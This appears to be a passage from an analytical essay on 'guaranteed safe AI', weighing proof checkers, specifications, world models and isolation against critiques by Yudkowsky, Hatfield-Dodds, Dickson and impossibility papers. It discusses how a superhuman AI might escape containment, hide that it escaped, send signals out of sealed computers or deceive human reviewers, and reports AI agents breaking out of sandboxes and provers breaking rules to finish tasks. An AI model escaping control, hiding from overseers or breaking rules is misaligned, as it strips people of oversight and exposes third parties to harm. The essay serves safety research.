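The upper limit matters because every container and every model of the physical world relies on known physics. If an AI found an unknown way to send a signal out of a sealed computer, a proof about the known ways would not cover it. But developers would need to know that their system was below the limit, and a hostile system above the limit would have reason to hide that.

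The claim is also limited to fields that scientists understand well, but Ammann argues that the method could still have a wide reach, because people could use the same workflow to build many narrow applications. Her most ambitious example is a defence against engineered viruses:

1. Analyse the DNA sequences that somebody could assemble with laboratory equipment, and mark those whose proteins might help a virus to enter human cells.
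2. Develop an antibody against each of these proteins, and refuse to synthesise any sequence for which no antibody works.
3. Look for the marked sequences in large numbers of environmental samples, and equip clinics to make the antibodies.

She concedes that this is too hard for now, but the plan shows how narrow results might add up to broad protection. Only a small part of it is a proof, though, and the rest is laboratory work and public health.

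### A more capable generator

The four tasks differ in how much harder they get as the generator improves, and in whether people would notice a failure in time.

The checker stays the most reliable part as the generator improves. It is a fixed program of a few thousand lines, and its length doesn't depend on how capable the generator is. A better generator would be better at finding the checker's remaining faults, but each repair makes the next fault harder to find. People can also keep the accepted proofs and run them through other checkers later. This would expose a false proof, though perhaps only after the output had taken effect, so it helps most with outputs that don't have to be used immediately.

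The specification gets harder to write when the generator can choose among many outputs, because a more capable generator knows more ways to do harm. A participant in the online debate about these proposals gave the example of a program that sends only ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet, where they trigger an unknown fault. The program's author could prove that it does what its owner wants, but proving that it damages nothing else would require describing every system it might contact, including faults that nobody has found.

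The world model has a similar weakness. A better AI is more likely to find the cases the world model gets wrong, even though the river itself does not change. Monitors can catch some of these errors, mainly where harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it.

If the specification permits only one output, a weak generator and a superhuman one must both return that output or decline. The output can still be harmful, because the specification or the model may be wrong, but a more capable generator can't make it worse.

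Nothing similar helps with isolation, which gets harder as the AI gets better at finding flaws in software and influencing people. A failure may also be hard to detect, because an escaped AI would have reason to hide. OpenAI did not connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents until a week after the attack ended. So even if the other three tasks become manageable, most of the original difficulty may remain in isolating the AI.

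### Isolation compared with alignment

Critics argue that isolating a superhuman AI may be as hard as aligning it. Isolation has to withstand every method a more intelligent system might devise, much as alignment has to hold in every situation, and people may not get a second attempt at either.

People can increase isolation by taking things away, an advantage missing from this comparison. They can remove channels, shorten runs, withhold knowledge of the outside world, and prove properties of the container. There is no equally simple way to give an AI better aims. However, each restriction also makes the AI less useful, so the dispute is over whether people can confine an AI strictly enough to be safe while leaving it useful enough to matter.

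In a 2021 group conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a participant suggested using AI only on well-specified problems, with people approving an action only if they understood why it was good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that nothing people could do with such an AI would be "powerful enough to save the world". He expected other groups to build AGI within three months to two years of the first, and one of them to destroy humanity unless somebody had prevented it. His example of a powerful enough AI was one that designs molecular machines. He argued that people could not judge those designs by inspection because they cannot reliably predict what a DNA sequence for a new protein will lead to.

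Another participant proposed that people check the AI's arguments or proofs instead of its designs. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could deceive people through the text, or manipulate them in ways they would not understand even afterwards. He concluded that "you must have some prior belief about the superintelligence being aligned" before reading the text.

This is a serious objection to any plan in which people read an AI's explanations, including those in which the AI helps them write a specification. It is much weaker against formal proofs, because he was talking about English text. A program that checks a proof has no beliefs to manipulate, and it can discard the proof afterwards.

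### What an AI that only proves theorems could do

Yudkowsky discussed that narrower case in the same month with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, who asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that if proving theorems were enough to save the world, without the AI having to explain them to people, this line of research "would immediately trump everything else". He added that he would not know how to build such an AI safely.

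He illustrated the point with the ABC conjecture, a problem about how addition relates to prime factors. If aliens promised an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof, it might be enough to build a "shallow mind" that practised against itself, memorised a vast number of simple proof patterns and searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He was not sure this would work but did not rule it out. He doubted the reward, because he saw little overlap between proving such a theorem and solving alignment.

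AI systems have since proved many results that people had not, and none has had an effect like the aliens' gift. This somewhat supports his doubt, although nobody chose those problems for their value to safety. Proponents, however, want thousands of dull theorems, each showing that some program lacks a certain kind of fault, and do not need a single decisive one. Ammann writes that verified software could let defenders leave the "cyber cat-and-mouse game" entirely, whereas an AI that only finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders.

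Whether that would be enough depends on the danger people expect. Secure software would help a great deal if the danger comes from many AI systems of roughly similar ability, but if Yudkowsky's two-year deadline is right, it wouldn't stop someone else from building a lethal AI that attacks in another way.

Proofs might also help rivals to slow down together, which would extend the deadline. Ammann suggests that a government could prove that a computing centre had stayed below an agreed limit when training an AI. It could do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The critic Andrew Dickson asks how an inspector would know that the proof describes the machine actually in use, and that the machine has no hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. This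 is a reasonable direction, but it adds another device that both sides have to trust.

### From a tool to an agent

Even a useful and well-isolated theorem prover might not remain just a tool. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that limiting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because somebody will ask the tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeat. The only difference between a tool and an agent is then a "trivial for-loop", a few lines of code that repeat a step.

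At the tank, the loop would read the gauge, ask for a schedule, carry it out and start again. This is safe if the gatekeeper is part of the loop and each proof also shows that the schedule leaves the tank in a condition from which another safe schedule exists. There will then always be a safe next schedule, as long as the model of the tank holds. The danger is that somebody takes the generator and builds the loop without the gatekeeper, which no proof about the original arrangement can prevent.

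Omohundro replied that people do not need AI with goals of its own. He thought an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. He agreed that turning a powerful tool into an agent is trivial, and said this is why the surrounding infrastructure needs proofs too. Another participant objected that an AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge". His plan ultimately requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then would be the riskiest. This is a large concession because it makes the method's safety depend on nearly universal adoption.

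Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Omohundro answers that nobody has to give up machine learning, since a neural network can do the searching. That works for problems people can state formally, but not for conversation or most work that depends on individual people, which Ammann also excludes. If companies keep using general AI for that work, somebody still has to make it safe. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software but concludes that it is no substitute for safety work, which seems right.

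### Whether the help would come too late

In his objection about timing, Dickson accepts that AI will help to prove theorems but expects it to help much less with models and specifications. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, and he sees no reason to think that adding AI systems of only expert ability would finish it. If the method needs a superintelligence, he concludes, "this will indeed be 'too late'", because the danger would have arrived first.

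Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that useful help will arrive much earlier, as assistants for people who write models. These would suggest parts of a model and propose changes, as programming assistants do today for code. She also cites progress in proving, with the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, having risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

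She has turned out to be right about proofs. General models that are not superintelligent now write Lean proofs of research results. Omohundro had passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that looks about right or even cautious. The evidence on specifications is more mixed, since about a quarter of the hand-checked successes in the 2025 vericoding benchmark had proved something other than what people originally intended. Dickson's objection is therefore much weaker than it was for software, but it is still strong for biology, where the scientific knowledge is missing.

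Protective infrastructure can also arrive too late. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, when little of it existed. Waiting for a better prover would not have helped, because the AI was already capable enough to be dangerous and the containers were ordinary software. Omohundro expected something like this, writing that the transition to provably safe technology might involve "great hardship and loss of life".

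### Two impossibility results

If isolation is the weak point, an alternative might be to certify the generator itself. The theorems in two recent papers are narrower than the papers' claim that a general AI cannot be provably safe.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a system that either answers a question or says "don't know". They define three properties:

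- The system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, a system A judges whether programs always finish. A program G runs A on G's own code, then runs forever if A answers "always finishes", and stops otherwise. The argument assumes that A itself always stops and takes four steps:

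1. If A answered "always finishes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system never gives this answer.
2. G therefore always stops.
3. The opposite answer would also be false, so A has to say "don't know".
4. People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that G always stops. They have solved a case that A cannot.

The theorem is about a system that answers questions, so it applies to a generator and checker together but not to the checking of a given proof. The pair will never certify certain true statements about itself. The human argument assumes that A is sound, and that assumption cannot be used within A. Adding it to A produces a new system with a new G. This limit leaves some true statements uncertified but lets no false ones through, and it does not apply to a schedule for a tank.

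Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of safety matters more for this dispute. It would count a generator as safe even if it broke into a hospital's computers while searching, as long as it then returned only correct proofs. The theorem therefore has no bearing on the risk from the generator itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that practical systems may rely on different ones.

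Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, does address the certification of a system. The main tool is Rice's theorem of 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The paper extends this to systems that rewrite themselves. Let P be the safety property, x a program and Φ(x) its next version. Then, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether

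x satisfies P exactly when Φ(x) satisfies P.

Using a second AGI as a supervisor doesn't help, according to the paper, because the same theorem applies to the supervisor.

Omohundro had already answered arguments of this kind. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but engineers can design a particular program to make a proof about it possible, as the developers of seL4 did. The same reply applies to Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Suppose the tank's controller replaces its schedule every night, and accepts a new one only with a proof that the tank cannot overflow and that another safe schedule will exist the next night. One proof about this rule covers all the controller's future versions, even if it changes forever. Gumbau Mezquita's paper acknowledges that restricting how a system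 may change can avoid the theorem, though this somewhat limits self-improvement.

For any "bounded verification scheme" that is fixed in advance and never rejects correct behaviour, the paper also constructs an unsafe system that passes at every stage of its evolution. But the definition covers only schemes that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage, which describes testing. The tank's proof, by contrast, covers infinitely many inflow patterns without trying any of them.

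The paper agrees with the proponents about the arrangement discussed here, in which an AI must attach a proof to each action. It accepts that the verifier then "remains fast and tractable", although the AI cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long.

One observation in the paper does help the critics. A system that starts to act before anyone has finished verifying it acts without a certificate in the meantime. A generator does this from its first training run, and most likely always will. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a network with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools, and the models that now prove research theorems are probably much larger.

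### A generator without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, has proposed making the generator itself safer. His Scientist AI, which he and colleagues described in 2025, would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability. Ammann mentions using an earlier form of the idea to draw hypotheses for world models from the scientific literature. That version builds on GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to produce many good candidates in proportion to their quality, instead of only the best one.

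The tank example shows the advantage of keeping several theories. Suppose, with invented figures, that two theories fit the river's records. Under the first, which has a probability of 95%, the inflow never exceeds 12 units an hour. Under the second, which has a probability of 5%, there is a 2% chance that a storm will bring 20 units an hour for long enough to make the tank overflow under the approved schedule. The overall chance of an overflow is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, but an AI that reported only the more probable theory would put it at zero.

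If such an AI really had no goals, it would have no reason to escape, hide messages or leave gaps in a specification. That would reduce generator risk at its source, even before any check. It would also narrow the alignment problem, since developers would need to show that the AI has no aims, rather than that its aims are good in every situation.

People have long disagreed about whether training can produce such an AI. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo expected that an AI trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky thought that the abilities needed for hard intellectual work and for acting in the world have too much in common to separate. He compared separating them to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones.

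The evidence since then doesn't settle the question. The strongest provers are general models, and some have broken rules to finish a task, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But developers deliberately trained them to act and persist, so their behavior is weak evidence about an AI trained only to predict. A proof about the outputs wouldn't settle the question either, because an AI with hidden goals could supply the same proof. Someone could also turn a predictor into an agent with the same loop that works on a tool, by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a given result.

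Developers can both make the generator safer and check its output. Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about much else, but both favour using several methods. In the earlier invented figures, developers had an even chance of aligning the AI, and the four tasks together had about a 34% chance of failing. If the 34% holds even against a hostile AI, using both methods leaves a risk of 0.5 × 0.34, or about 17%. But suppose developers relied on the check and put less work into aligning the AI, so that their chance of success fell to 20%. The risk would then be 0.8 × 0.34, or about 27%, even though the checker worked as well as before.
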